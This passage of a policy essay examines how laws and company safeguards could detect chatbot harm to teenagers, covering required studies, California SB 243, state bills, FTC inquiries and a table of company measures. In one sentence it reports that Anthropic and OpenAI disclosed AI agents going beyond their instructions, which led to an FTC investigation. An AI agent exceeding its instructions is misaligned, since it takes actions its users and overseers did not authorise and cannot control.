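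Lawmakers could require the largest companies to run a long-term comparison with a holdout group of consenting teenagers and publish the results. Every company would then have similar evidence, so none would suffer for being the only one to look. But a company could choose a study too short or too small to find anything, so independent scientists should approve the design before the study starts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest making companies release internal research after a set period, though they worry that this would discourage companies from doing any. They argue that companies should at least disclose which experiments they have run, as medical researchers already do with many drug trials.

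Another approach is to protect companies that study harm in good faith. American aviation has done something similar since 1976. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. For chatbots, a law could stop plaintiffs from using a study to seek punitive damages if the company had registered it in advance, published it within a year and acted on the result. Without those conditions, a company could label embarrassing documents "safety research" and keep them out of court. Victims should still be able to sue for their injuries.

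Independent auditors can check whether a company did what it promised, but they are unlikely to discover a harm that nobody has measured. The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits at the company's expense, which gives auditors some reason to stay on good terms with their clients. The Meta settlement also provides for an auditor, but Meta's obligations end after ten years (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

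Required studies would do the most to find harm that develops slowly, because companies could not choose whether to look for it. Auditors could then check the data, and legal protection could encourage research beyond what is required.

### Laws and inquiries that cover chatbots

American law doesn't require companies to show that a general-purpose chatbot is safe for teenagers before they release it. A November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The Food and Drug Administration has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care.

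California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the main state laws on companion chatbots. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must also tell users they know to be minors to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 without waiting for a regulator to act (Mills 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

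Most of SB 243 is about responding to danger, but from July 2027 it also requires companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. This is a weak form of monitoring because referrals could double if users were in more distress, if the company had twice as many users, or if its software became more sensitive to signs of crisis. The figure would be much more useful if companies reported it per 100,000 users, by age group and for each version of the chatbot.

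New York also requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to software. This may detect a crisis in one conversation, but the state won't learn whether the chatbot helped cause it. According to the law professor Bernstein in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, a Vermont law bans designs that foreseeably cause emotional harm or compulsive use. The ban itself won't detect harm, but a company would have difficulty obeying it without studying its users. Bernstein also favors mandatory risk assessments and independent audits. She thinks age limits would meet less resistance now than after companion chatbots become part of ordinary teenage life.

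State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). Ambrose, who works at a think tank partly funded by technology companies, warns of a moral panic and conflicting state rules. She opposes blanket bans but supports transparency, so she and Bernstein might both support a duty to publish comparable safety data.

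The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began a study of companion chatbots in September 2025. The FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not Anthropic, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children, before and after release. One commissioner, Holyoak, wrote that employees might have warned their companies that they were not doing enough to protect young users. The study could uncover such warnings, but it can't reveal a harm that no company has measured.

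A separate FTC investigation covers Anthropic and OpenAI. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported it after both companies had disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that in October the agency demanded documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The investigation mainly responds to known incidents, and nothing indicates that it concerns teenagers' mental health.

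### What the companies do themselves

| Company | Main safeguards | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Age estimates, parental controls, alerts to parents, published figures on distress | A crisis in one conversation, and changes in how common distress is |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chats for under-18s since November 2025 | Little, because the ban is a precaution |
| Google | Stricter rules for teenagers, and a way for parents to turn off Gemini for under-13s | Little about effects on users |
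| Meta | Limits on what its chatbots discuss with teenagers, whose access to AI characters it suspended in January 2026 | Little, because these are also precautions |
| Anthropic | Minimum age of 18, and software that looks for signs of younger users or suicidal thoughts | A crisis in one conversation |

Meta's limits cover subjects such as self-harm and inappropriate relationships. eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure* cites critics who said harmful conversations continued despite the companies' safeguards.

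OpenAI's alerts to parents are the most direct attempt to detect a crisis at home. But in a test that Brinsa describes, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately dangerous conversations. With four accounts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so OpenAI should publish the results of a much larger test.

OpenAI also comes closest to monitoring harm across all its users, by publishing estimates of their distress. These estimates would be more useful if OpenAI gave separate figures for teenagers and for each randomly assigned version of ChatGPT.

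Bans on young users can make harm to them harder to see. A 15-year-old who tells Character.AI that she is 19 will count as an adult in the company's records unless its age checks catch her. If she then becomes dependent on one of its characters, the company will still record no cases of dependence among under-18s.
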